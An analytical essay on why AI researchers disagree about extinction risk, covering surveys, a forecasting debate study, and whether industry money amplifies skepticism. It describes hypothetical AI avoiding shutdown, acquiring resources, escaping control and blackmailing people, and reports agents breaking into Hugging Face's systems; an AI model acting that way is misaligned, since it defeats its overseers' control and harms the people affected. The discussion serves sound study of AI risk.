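Much of what the public learned in 2026 about AI researchers' opinions dated from 2024. AI Impacts took about two years to publish its latest survey, and UCL's paper came out in March 2026, more than a year and a half after its respondents had answered. When they answered, none of the respondents had seen the models of 2025 and 2026 or knew that OpenAI's agents would break into Hugging Face's systems.

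Some opinions from that period already look outdated. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 76 percent thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. By November 2026, *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* reported that it was very hard to find a concrete task that AI researchers were confident AI could not do soon. It says academics are still a bit more cautious about the future than the safety community, but adds that present systems can do so much that "not much speculation is needed".

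Alexander thinks that researchers' estimates of extinction risk would probably be higher now. That seems likely, but in AI Impacts' earlier surveys the median estimate for extremely bad outcomes was 5 percent in 2016, 2022 and 2023, even though AI went from a specialist subject to a product used by hundreds of millions of people over that period. If that much progress didn't move the median, more progress might not either. However, so many people answer exactly 5 percent that opinion can shift a good deal without changing the median.

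*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favored slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. This suggests that researchers have become more willing to slow down, but UCL's 2024 survey asked only whether AI should be developed as quickly as possible, and someone who said no might have been content with the existing pace. Researchers might also want to slow AI because of lost jobs or cyberattacks, so support for slowing down can't replace an up-to-date estimate of extinction risk.

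## How much of the split comes from uncertainty about unbuilt systems?

Many researchers answer "5 percent" when a survey asks about extinction, probably because none of them can calculate the answer. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a review of AI dangers, notes that there is no standard method for estimating p(doom). Each estimate is one person's judgment of how soon powerful AI will arrive, how hard it will be to align and how well governments will respond. The estimates listed in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) range from zero for LeCun to about 50 percent for Hinton and Christiano and almost 100 percent for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Roman Yampolskiy, two of the most pessimistic writers on AI. Axios gave Hinton's estimate as 10 to 20 percent, so even one person's number can vary.

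The case for a genuine dispute starts from this range, because the evidence can't rule out most of these numbers.

### Why nobody can calculate the risk

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, explains why the risk is hard to estimate. Most risk estimates come from past cases. An insurer looks up how often similar drivers have crashed, and its answer might vary by 20 percent depending on which drivers it counts as similar. No past case is similar to extinction by AI. Forecasters have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents, but none of these helps anyone judge whether people will build a superintelligence or lose control of it. *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, by the blogger titotal, points out that a trend line through the deaths AI has already caused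 would probably give a tiny chance of extinction, but that this estimate would apply only to current AI.

A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Astronomers have never seen an asteroid end a civilization, but they have observed thousands of small impacts, know how impacts become rarer with size, and can calculate how much dust would ruin the world's harvests. Nobody has a comparable theory of AI. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power human-level AI would need by comparing it with the brain, but those estimates don't address whether people would stay in control of it.

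That leaves personal judgment, which other people might trust if the forecaster had a good record. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no record would be long enough. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one of them never gives a number below 1 percent. They calculate that it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95 percent sure that the better forecaster would have the better score. The number is that large mainly because they assume the two forecasters predict different events. If both answered the same questions, much of the luck would cancel out and about 100,000 forecasts would be enough, which is still far too many to be practical.

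The argument works less well against someone who puts the risk at 20 percent. If the events that a forecaster rates at 20 percent happen 1 percent of the time, a few dozen questions will expose the error. But those questions would be about elections or chip prices, and skill at forecasting these may not carry over to extinction.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments shouldn't base AI restrictions on estimates of extinction risk. They also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who think AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and because people who work on AI safety can show commitment by stating a high p(doom). They admit that forecasters might also have reasons to guess too low, but set those reasons aside because they think the burden of proof falls on whoever wants restrictions.

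The first reader to comment on the essay objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident that restrictions are unnecessary, or that they are "likely to increase" the risk, as the essay claims. This objection seems right. Their argument counts against an estimate of 0.01 percent as much as one of 20 percent, so it is a reason to admit ignorance rather than to be skeptical of the risk. Where they place the burden of proof also depends on a judgment about inductive risk, meaning which error would be worse. Someone who thinks ignoring a real danger is the worse mistake would place the burden on the other side.

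It is unclear what forecasters assume people will do about AI risk when they give a p(doom). An astronomer can calculate the chance of an impact assuming nobody tries to deflect the asteroid, but forecasters of AI risk usually include the safety work and regulation they expect. If someone says 1 percent because they expect strict laws, their estimate is poor evidence against the need for those laws.

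### What each side argues

In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), a nonprofit that studies how well people predict events, paid 22 people to debate AI extinction risk for eight weeks. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) records both sides' arguments in unusual detail.

The concerned participants begin by arguing that an AI system, whatever its goal, is more likely to achieve it if it has more resources and nobody can switch it off. It would therefore tend to seek resources and avoid being shut down, which researchers call instrumental convergence. Developers don't know how to give a system exactly the goal they intend, and it may learn one that looks right in training but leads to very different behavior in new situations. Once AI can do the work of human AI researchers, it could speed up its own development, leaving people little time between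 the first useful systems and uncontrollable ones. Such a system could act without robots, by using computers or by bribing and blackmailing people. It might kill people without hating them, either because they could interfere with its plans or as a side effect of using the Earth's resources for something else. Companies have strong commercial reasons to press ahead before anyone has solved these problems.

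The skeptics dispute almost every step. They argue that a machine could have an enormous variety of goals, few of which require killing everyone. One skeptic noted that people kill cockroaches in their homes, but nobody tries to hunt down every cockroach on Earth. Deception and violence are risky and use up resources, so a capable system might avoid them, and a system trained on human writing might pick up human values. The skeptics also argue that people would notice early failures and react, that new technology spreads slowly, that robotics is behind, and that some people live in places that are very hard to reach. If many AI systems of similar power exist, they may have reasons to restrain one another. Most of all, the skeptics distrust long theoretical arguments about machines that nobody has observed.

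A large part of the gap comes from what each side treats as the default. A skeptic might think that extinction requires five things to go wrong and give each a 25 percent chance, which puts the risk of extinction at about 0.1 percent. A concerned researcher might think that survival requires five things to go right. Even if each has a 95 percent chance, the risk that at least one fails is about 23 percent. Neither set of assumptions is absurd, and the results are close to the two groups' actual estimates. Both calculations can mislead if the steps depend on each other. For example, a system clever enough to escape control is also more likely to be able to overcome whatever people do next.

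The two sides also chose different historical comparisons. The concerned participants noted that many large mammals died out after humans arrived on their continents. The skeptics pointed to technologies that took decades to spread and to disasters that never came, such as the computer failures predicted for the year 2000.

*Why They Disagree*, a working paper about AI debates on Lex Fridman's podcast, sorts the disputed premises into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. In FRI's project, the causal premises seem to have mattered most. Both groups thought it about 90 percent likely that AI would outperform people in more than 95 percent of economically relevant fields by 2100, and even the skeptics tended to think a 1 percent risk of extinction was high. They disagreed about what such an AI would do and how people would respond.

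### Eight weeks of paid argument

FRI chose participants who disagreed strongly about AI risk. Nine of the eleven skeptics were superforecasters, people with exceptional records of forecasting, mostly on short-term political and economic questions. The other two were experts in relevant fields. All eleven skeptics had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1 percent in an earlier FRI tournament. The eleven concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well. FRI paid everyone by the hour, and the median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the median concerned participant.

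Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, and both had to summarize the other's view. They also argued on a private forum, and most of the skeptics questioned experts from Google DeepMind and elsewhere. By the end, both groups could describe their opponents' best arguments much as those opponents did, so misunderstanding is unlikely to explain their disagreement.

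The median skeptic's estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10 percent to 0.12 percent, while the median concerned participant's fell from 25 percent to 20 percent. The debate accounted for little of this slight convergence. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously that spring.

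FRI defined catastrophe strictly, as extinction or a collapse that left fewer than a million people or almost no economy for at least a million years. A permanent AI takeover that left most people alive would not count, so the estimates leave out part of what the concerned fear. But the definition doesn't explain the gap, because the medians were still 32 percent and 1 percent when FRI asked about AI killing more than 60 percent of humanity within five years.

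The groups' forecasts for the distant future were much closer. The concerned saw a 40 percent chance of a very bad outcome within the next thousand years, and the skeptics saw a 30 percent chance. These outcomes included extinction, the loss of half the population and widespread misery. The concerned expected most of that danger before 2100, while the skeptics spread it over the whole period. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median skeptic expected this in 2450.

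FRI also wanted to find cruxes that someone could settle by 2030. The participants and staff thought of about 250, and FRI collected forecasts on the most promising. The table shows seven of these questions, with each group's median answers (concerned first, skeptics second).

| Would this happen by 2030? | Chance that it happens | Risk by 2100 if it does | Risk by 2100 if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
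| Testers find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% / 1% | 25% / 1% | 22.8% / 0.10% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 20% / 3% | 6% / 0.10% | 32.4% / 0.10% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction risk at 5% or more | 30% / 5% | 28% / 1% | 16.7% / 0.02% |
| Experts agree on a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% / 5% | 2% / 0.10% | 23.8% / 0.10% |
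| AI kills large and growing numbers of people in two separate events | 5% / 0.25% | 17% / 1.3% | 23.4% / 0.10% |
| Major powers are at war for at least a year | 11.5% / 2% | 40% / 0.20% | 18.9% / 0.12% |
| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year from 2023 | 25% / 10% | 25% / 0.10% | 25% / 0.10% |

The question in the top row did the most to narrow the gap between the groups. FRI had in mind tests by METR, a nonprofit that checks AI systems for dangerous abilities. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate its effect with a skeptic and a concerned participant who started 22.7 percentage points apart. If testers found these abilities, the gap would grow to about 30 points, because the concerned participant would become much more worried and the skeptic hardly at all. If they found nothing, it would shrink to about 19 points. With a combined 22 percent chance of a positive finding, the expected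 gap is a little under 22 points, so the best crux would remove only about 5 percent of their disagreement.

The small effect was partly inevitable, because people whose beliefs are consistent can't expect new evidence to move them in a particular direction. If they did, they should already have moved. A skeptic who puts the risk at 0.1 percent can't consistently see more than a 10 percent chance of ever raising that estimate to 1 percent. But the small effect also suggests that no event the groups could expect before 2030 would settle their disagreement.

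The most informative question for both groups was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The concerned would lower their forecast to 6 percent if leading alignment researchers became less worried, while the median skeptic's forecast wouldn't change. One of the five researchers that FRI named was Christiano, whose forecast of even odds in November 2026 gives the concerned little reason to worry less. Other popular topics were poor cruxes. Economic growth of 4 percent would have changed neither group's median. Ten participants thought that world growth above 15 percent in a single year would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make it less likely, and four saw no effect.

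These conditional forecasts are unstable. When the concerned group spent about ten minutes considering the two deadly events in the table, their median forecast of the risk if those events happened was 37 percent. When they spent about an hour on a version of the same question, it fell to 17 percent, lower than their forecast if the events didn't happen. Presumably some of them had realized that disasters would force governments to act. A journal version of the study, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025), appeared in *Risk Analysis*.

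### What disagreement without a sponsor can prove

Nobody paid FRI's participants to reach a particular conclusion, and most of the skeptics were generalist forecasters with no obvious stake in AI companies. Their doubt is good evidence that people aren't skeptical only because the industry pays for skepticism. Participants on both sides also engaged with the question at length, so it is hard to dismiss either side as uninformed.

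However, Open Philanthropy, the large funder that LeCun blames for spreading fear, paid for the project. Its staff also recommended some of the concerned participants and much of the skeptics' reading. If the funding influenced anyone, it should have moved the skeptics toward concern, but their median rose by only 0.02 percentage points. An earlier effect is harder to rule out, because many of the concerned participants came from a community that Open Philanthropy supports, and an eight-week study can't show how they formed their views.

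FRI's results also can't show how large the split is among AI researchers, because FRI recruited people from both ends of the range and most of its skeptics weren't AI scientists. The results don't rule out amplification either.

### Does unfamiliarity explain skepticism?

Skeptics outside FRI's project may not know the arguments. Severin Field (2025) tested this idea in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* by surveying 111 AI experts, mostly academics. They fell roughly into two groups: those who saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to think that people could always switch it off, and those who saw future AI as an agent that might resist control.

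Many of the experts knew little about basic AI safety ideas. Sixty-three percent had at most heard of instrumental convergence, and 58 percent had at most heard of scalable oversight, the problem of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, 15 percent agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41 percent of the rest. Field concludes that some skepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with it.

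Familiarity with AI safety concepts probably explains some of the disagreement, but the evidence is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the claim that catastrophic risks are overstated was 0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5 percent of the variation in answers. Worry could also lead to familiarity, because people who worry about AI have more reason to read about it. About a tenth of the sample were safety researchers, most of them from a fellowship program that supported the survey, and they were the most familiar with the terms and the most worried. Only about 10 percent of the people Field contacted replied.

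Field also gave each participant one of four short readings, including an argument for concern by the computer scientist Stuart Russell and a magazine article that didn't mention extinction. None had a clear effect on opinions. A few minutes of reading is a weak test, but FRI's skeptics studied the arguments for a median of 80 hours and remained skeptical. Ignorance of the arguments may explain why some researchers have never worried about extinction, but it doesn't explain why informed skeptics remain unconvinced.

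Field's respondents agreed on more than their division into two camps suggests. Although 43 percent thought people overstate catastrophic risks, 77 percent thought technical AI researchers should be concerned about them, so some evidently held both views.

### Have views moved with the evidence?

The Forecasting Research Institute now regularly surveys a larger panel of experts and superforecasters. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that both groups raised their expectations for AI between summer 2025 and spring 2026. The panel rates AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale on which credit cards are a 7, electricity is an 8 and agriculture is a 9. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, though 74 percent of panelists stayed within a point of their earlier forecast.

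These changes look small given how quickly AI improved. In May 2026, the median expert expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80 percent reliability by 2030. That month, METR measured a model that could complete tasks of about three hours with the same reliability. In November, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* reported that the length of task AI can complete half the time was doubling about every 3.6 months. If the length at 80 percent reliability grew as fast, AI would have reached eight hours before the end of 2026. Superforecasters have underestimated AI progress before. In FRI's 2022 tournament, they expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts expected 2030, but AI systems reached gold-medal scores in July 2025.

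The skeptics' error about the speed of AI progress doesn't show that they were wrong about extinction. FRI's update doesn't report a new estimate of extinction risk, and people can agree about what AI will be able to do but still disagree about the consequences. METR (2025) likewise noted that experts disagreed about the implications of its measurements of AI's ability to do AI research. Still, the median skeptic in 2023 relied partly on the argument that dangerous AI was a long way off, and that argument is now weaker.

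Some people, including Hinton, have changed their minds publicly. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026) that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030, largely because of how fast it advanced in mathematics. He changed his mind about timing rather than extinction. Among FRI's participants in 2023, the concerned gave AI a 10 percent chance of solving novel math problems by 2030 and the skeptics gave it 20 percent, but neither group's median estimate of the risk would have changed much if it did.

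The researcher Ege Erdil knows the same results and still expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a discussion Patel published in November 2026, Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance that AI would rapidly improve itself past every human expert before 2029. His median date for the full automation of work was 2040. He and Patel disagree by around a decade, which is a much narrower dispute than whether such AI is possible.

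Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan's essay *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026) is a harder case. They call AI transformative, expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the prospect that AI will automate AI research. But they don't assume this leads to superintelligence, and they still expect people and organizations to set the pace of change. Narayanan and Kapoor had already argued in 2025 that institutions adopt technology slowly, so this isn't a new argument for an old conclusion, which might have suggested the tactics of sponsored skeptics. Because the argument is about adoption, better AI doesn't by itself refute it. Evidence that companies and governments were handing over important decisions as quickly as AI improved would be a much more serious problem for their view.

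### Could either side be shown wrong?

Nobody can settle the argument by waiting for extinction, and surviving another year is little evidence against a forecast of disaster in 2060. Christiano's forecast is easier to test because it gives a high probability of takeover in the near future. If development continues at full speed for three years and no takeover happens, an observer who was undecided between his 50% risk and a risk near zero should halve the odds that Christiano is right. If companies slow down, however, Christiano can reasonably credit the slowdown for the absence of a takeover.

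The concerned group in FRI's study was less willing to lower its estimates in response to ordinary good news. If testers found no sign by 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown, the group's median would fall only from 25 percent to 22.8. It would fall much further if experts agreed on a solution to alignment, but a panel chosen by the concerned group would decide whether that had happened. An outsider could fairly ask the group to name a reassuring result that someone else could verify.

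The skeptics have a similar problem. Even if AI killed large and growing numbers of people in two separate events, their median estimate would be only 1.3 percent. That is thirteen times their starting figure, so they would be responding to the evidence, but a government waiting for them to sound alarmed would still be waiting after both events. Real events may also be too ambiguous to settle a crux. One of FRI's questions was whether a developer would try to disable an expensive AI system after it sought power, and hacking by an AI acting on its own counted as seeking power. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, but LeCun said they did what their operators had asked. He could make his view testable by saying how many such incidents he would expect at a company with well-designed tests.

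Narayanan and Kapoor came close to naming a crux in 2024. A forecasting site gave a 96 percent chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, and they wrote that if they thought parity in a meaningful sense was that likely, they would agree that managing the transition safely should be a global priority. They accepted the 96 percent under the site's definition, which relied on exam results, but thought exam results were too poor a guide to real work to matter much for policy. In their November 2026 essay with Bommasani, they see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. Ten days later, METR reported that AI was also improving on tasks that are hard to score. If that improvement continues until AI can do most open-ended professional work, then by their 2024 reasoning Narayanan and Kapoor should treat the transition as a global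 priority.

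## Do technology companies amplify researchers who doubt extinction risk?

In 2018 Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risks, published a paper on how people might use skepticism about superintelligence for political ends, as the tobacco industry had used doubt about the harms of smoking. He concluded that most of the skepticism he could find was honest. Skeptics weren't running advertising campaigns, much of the argument took place in peer-reviewed journals, and personal attacks were rare. One skeptic, Oren Etzioni, published a quotation comparing the philosopher Nick Bostrom to Donald Trump, but added an apology.

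Baum did see hints of other motives. Some academics seemed to play down superintelligence to protect their field, which had lost funding in the 1970s after its early predictions failed. Executives such as Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg also dismissed the danger when they had reason to fear regulation.

If companies started a campaign, Baum expected it to work even better than the tobacco industry's. Scientists outside the tobacco industry had measured the harm from cigarettes, but the people who understand AI best often build it. He compared this to leaving research on smoking and cancer to the agronomists who grow tobacco. Companies could also quote the many sincere skeptics who already had no industry ties, without paying anyone. Nobody could settle the question by experiment, and some of the companies ran the platforms where people get their news.

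Baum's forecast has been partly right. AI became valuable enough to defend, and its investors now spend tens of millions of dollars on politics. But he expected researchers with a stake in AI to keep supplying persuasive skeptics, and many of them, such as Hubinger at Anthropic, instead became prominent for warning about the risk. He also thought companies might deny that superintelligence was possible, but a company that openly aims to build it can't easily do that.

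Companies can resist regulation without amplifying doubt about extinction risk. Arguing that a law is expensive, badly drafted or helpful to China does little to change what the public thinks researchers believe. The best-documented spending, on the 2026 midterm elections, seems to have been mainly about regulation.

### Money in the 2026 midterms

Leading the Future, the industry's largest political network, launched in August 2025. It is built around a super PAC, a committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that OpenAI's president and investors in the company funded it. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz also backs it. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) reports that the industry's super PACs wanted to block state AI rules and punish lawmakers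 who pushed for them. A rival network, Public First, has money from Anthropic's chief executive and favors tighter regulation.

The two networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries, including $21.3 million to support or oppose one congressional candidate, Alex Bores, who had written an AI regulation bill as a New York State Assembly member. He lost in June. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) quotes him saying that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI". It also reports a watchdog's complaint that Leading the Future broke disclosure rules by routing more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations.

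After the primaries, the networks mostly avoided close races. Sledge calculated that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October. Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election and had $34 million left. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a group that monitors campaign finance, told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much the public despised new data centers.

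*AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most of the Republicans whom AI super PACs supported lost, as did their largest general election bet, in South Carolina. Public First called this "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", but as the rival network it had an interest in describing it that way.

Some of the more striking election figures are mainly about cryptocurrency, not AI. In *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, White (2026) found that the side backed by cryptocurrency and AI super PACs had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the next morning. But cryptocurrency groups spent about $170 million of the combined $250 million. White's later analysis, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, also explains why the industry's own success rates mean little. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency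 super PAC that the AI groups used as a model, won all 74 races in which its candidate was already the favorite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

These losses don't establish what the public thinks about extinction risk. Democrats won control of Congress, so many Republicans would have lost anyway, and *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) emphasizes anger about data centers. The spending is also weak evidence of amplified doubt, because a super PAC can defeat a candidate who wants to regulate AI without telling voters anything about what AI researchers believe. To show amplification, someone would have to count how many of the advertisements quoted skeptics or claimed that experts dismiss the danger.

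### Who pays for AI research?

Research funding is closer to the tobacco strategy because it can change which scientists people hear from. Jacobin's *Big Tech Is Taking Cues From Big Tobacco’s Playbook* made the comparison in 2023, after Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns about AI risk, recommended a 2021 paper on technology companies' ties to universities. The article predicted that executives would "no doubt wield academic research from corporate-linked experts" to protect their investments. Such ties make that possible, but don't show that it happened.

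*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) used the acknowledgments in 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences to identify who funded each one. The share with industry funding rose from 4 percent in 2016 to 11 percent in 2020, then fell to 9 percent in 2022.

| Funding acknowledged | Papers | Median citations | Share with high citation impact |
|---|---|---|---|
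| Industry | 4,801 | 86 | 12% |
| Public or nonprofit only | 25,190 | 44 | 4% |
| None | 19,820 | 10 | 2% |

Gnewuch and Ruas's figure of about one paper in ten looks low, given how many academic computer scientists have ties to big technology companies. They treat it as a lower bound because a researcher who once worked at Google, or who uses Google's computers for free, can publish a paper that acknowledges no company funding.

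Industry-funded papers are cited more often, but it isn't clear that the funding is the reason. Companies may fund strong research groups, and they also create widely cited tools, such as Meta's programming library PyTorch. Gnewuch and Ruas report a correlation of 0.133 between funding and citations, which means that funding accounts for less than 2 percent of the variation (the square of the correlation), not 13.3 percent as they say. They also call industry-funded research insular because it favors citing other industry-funded work, but by their own measure, papers with public funding or no funding favored their own kind even more.

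Gnewuch and Ruas didn't record anyone's views on risk, which is the main limitation of their study for the dispute over extinction. Well over half of the industry-funded papers were about language or computer vision, and a paper on recognizing pedestrians in photographs, for example, may have no bearing on extinction risk. The study's "industry" category also combines companies whose leaders warn of extinction with companies whose leaders dismiss the risk. The study shows that companies have enough money in the field to favor one side, but it doesn't show whether they do.

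### A method that could test the charge

*Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) comes much closer to the evidence needed, though it covers another subject. It examined 295 papers on social media in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. The researchers searched public records to see whether each of the 1,210 authors had been funded by, collaborated with or worked for Meta, X, Google or Microsoft. They counted a tie if it fell within the journal's disclosure period, which is three to five years.

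Bak-Coleman and colleagues found that 49 percent of the papers had at least one author with such a tie, but a reader could have discovered a tie from the paper itself in only 20 percent. Even among the 227 papers that declared no competing interests, 42 percent had one. These numbers are probably too low, because when the researchers checked editors' published CVs, they found that public data had revealed only 14 percent of the years in which a company had funded the editors.

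A few researchers accounted for most of the ties. Only 21 percent of authors had any, and the top 10 percent of authors received 79 percent of the support, measured in years of funding or collaboration. Researchers who had published six or more of the papers almost always had a tie. This resembles the industrial selection of heart-drug researchers, but companies may simply have approached the most successful people in the field.

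Some editors and reviewers also had ties to the companies. Editors with recent industry ties handled 35 percent of the papers that had academic editors, and about 30 percent of the reviewers who agreed to be named had such ties. Bak-Coleman and colleagues estimate that about 80 percent of the papers had an author, editor or reviewer with ties to industry. This category is much broader than papers that Meta paid for, since one reviewer's past grant is enough for a paper to count. Nobody knows how often these ties affected a decision.

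The clearest sign that industry ties may have influenced research was in the choice of subject. Researchers with such ties were overrepresented in work on why people share misinformation and underrepresented in work on how platforms themselves behave. That pattern might suit a company that prefers to blame users for its product's problems. Papers with industry ties also got about twice as much attention as independent ones. Companies' publicity could explain this, but so could their exclusive data, which can make papers more interesting.

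Nobody has yet applied this method to research on AI risk. A study would collect papers, trace each author's ties to AI companies over the previous few years, and record whether each paper treats extinction risk as serious. If companies that oppose regulation amplify doubt, papers with ties to those companies should be more skeptical than comparable independent papers, or skeptical papers with ties should get more attention than equally good ones without. The study would have to treat Nvidia and Anthropic as separate funders, because combining them could hide opposite effects. It should also examine which subjects companies fund. Funding a lot of research on how criminals misuse AI, and very little on whether developers can control it, would make loss of control look less important even if no paper denied the risk.

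### Do companies' arguments concern extinction?

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of the industry's political tactics. In 100 news articles, it identifies 249 instances of 27 types of tactic that can lead to regulatory capture. Coverage of the study compared these tactics with those of the tobacco, drug and oil industries, which makes it easy to cite the 249 cases as evidence that AI companies are manufacturing doubt.

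Of the 100 articles, 25 came from news about regulation and corporate influence that the researchers had shared with one another. The other 75 were Reuters articles from the periods around three global AI summits and the negotiations over the European Union's AI Act. Two people read each article and independently marked the tactics they saw. They agreed completely on 21 articles, partly on 44, and not at all on 35. They then discussed their differences and dropped any label they couldn't agree on. The discussion caught simple oversights, but with so little initial agreement, another team could have reached quite a different total.

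The 27 types include lobbying, officials who take jobs in the industry, disregard for copyright law, exaggerated claims about technology and bribery. None is specifically about extinction. The closest is "undermining risks/harms", which covers playing down any danger from AI, so a company that dismissed complaints about privacy would count. The study therefore doesn't show how many of the 249 instances concerned extinction risk, and there may have been very few.

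Companies and their allies most often argued that regulation stifles innovation, a claim that appeared in 16 of the 100 articles. Fifteen articles contained complaints about red tape, and 12 contained appeals to competitiveness. None of these arguments depends on doubting that AI could cause human extinction. Birhane and colleagues also mention a multimillion-dollar advertising campaign in which Meta addressed a different public worry by presenting data centers as good for farming towns in Iowa and New Mexico.

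The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight* quotes one of the researchers as saying that the findings don't establish a causal link between companies' tactics and citizens' loss of influence. The team also doesn't claim to have measured how much capture occurs or what it achieves.

Birhane and colleagues also cite an analysis of AI coverage in the *New York Times*, in which 67 percent of quotations came from representatives of technology companies and 6 percent from civil society groups. This shows that companies get a lot of attention, but it doesn't show that skeptics do, because a quotation from Altman or Amodei about the dangers of AI would count toward the 67 percent.

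### The "black box" claim

The clearest known case of an AI investor misinforming policymakers about the science is a single sentence from 2023. A neural network stores what it has learned in billions of numbers, which its training sets automatically. Researchers can read all the numbers but usually can't say what they mean, so people call such a system a black box. This matters to the extinction debate because a developer who can't see why an AI behaves well will find it harder to know whether it will keep behaving well.

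In a letter to President Joe Biden, Andreessen Horowitz noted that supporters of AI safety guidelines often mention this problem, but claimed that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue". It told the UK Parliament the same thing. If Anyone Builds It's *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?* quotes the sentence and describes the reaction to it. Martin Casado, one of the firm's partners, made a similar claim to a US Senate forum on December 6, 2023, writing that "recent advances by the AI industry have now solved this problem" (Casado 2023, *Written Statement of Martin Casado*).

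The firm's argument depended on this claim. The firm wanted governments to leave open-source AI alone, and Casado argued that open-source software is safe because huge numbers of people examine every line and find the flaws. This is reasonable for ordinary software, whose behavior follows from lines that a programmer can read. But an AI model's behavior depends mostly on its learned numbers, and publishing those numbers doesn't make them understandable. Casado's argument would apply to AI much better if someone had solved the black box problem.

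Nobody had solved interpretability, the problem of understanding what happens inside AI models. Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, said the claim was "not within the bounds of reasonable misinterpretation". In 2024 Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, said it was accurate to say that people don't understand how neural networks work. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have made similar admissions. Amodei calls working out what models are thinking "a task of overriding importance", which implies that it is unfinished. In January 2025, more than a year after the letter, researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Harvard, MIT and elsewhere published a paper on the field's unsolved problems, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*.

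An example from December 2024 shows how far the field had come. Researchers at Transluce, an independent laboratory, studied a small AI model that gave 9.11 as bigger than 9.9. They looked at which parts of the model were most active when it answered, and found that some of them were associated with dates, the September 11 attacks and Bible verses. In a calendar or a Bible, 9.11 comes after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed the parts associated with dates and verses, the model gave the right answer. Yudkowsky applauded, but pointed out that the same error would have been trivial to fix in a five-line program.

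More than a dozen people signed the letter to Biden, including LeCun (then at Meta), the programmer John Carmack and the economist Tyler Cowen. Carmack later said that he "hadn’t proofread" the text, and that the sentence was "clearly incorrect, but I don’t care much about that issue". Casado also conceded, when pressed, that the claim was untrue. *Do experts understand what’s going on inside AIs?* found no evidence that the firm or any signatory had told either government about the mistake. That page comes from a website for a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who are hardly neutral, having campaigned against building superintelligence, but the Senate statement is public and shows that Casado made the claim.

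This counts as amplification here because it made a view look better supported among researchers than it was. A White House official who saw LeCun's name would naturally assume that a leading expert on neural networks had approved a technical statement about them. As Carmack's explanation shows, people can sign an open letter because they agree with its general message, and the sponsor can then use their reputations to support every sentence in it.

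The case's relevance to extinction is less clear. Many skeptics presumably accept that AI models are black boxes and still think extinction absurd. However, Casado's statement opens with a section called "The Threat of AI Doomerism", in which he complains that people who predict the end of humanity offer "minimal or no data". The false claim therefore helped to dismiss concern about extinction, even though it was about something narrower.

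It also isn't clear that the firm lied. Nanda thought almost any machine-learning researcher should have known better, but the sentence may have come from a lobbyist who had read an excited account of recent progress. Some people who work on AI safety have wondered whether interpretability researchers' own publicity misled outsiders. We can't tell from Casado's later admission what he believed in 2023. The lack of a correction is more damaging, because by then at least two of the people involved knew that policymakers had been given false information. Nobody has shown that the sentence changed a decision, but it was at least relevant to the work of the House of Lords committee that received the UK version. The committee's inquiry considered open and closed models, according to techUK's *House of Lords inquiry report on LLMs released*.

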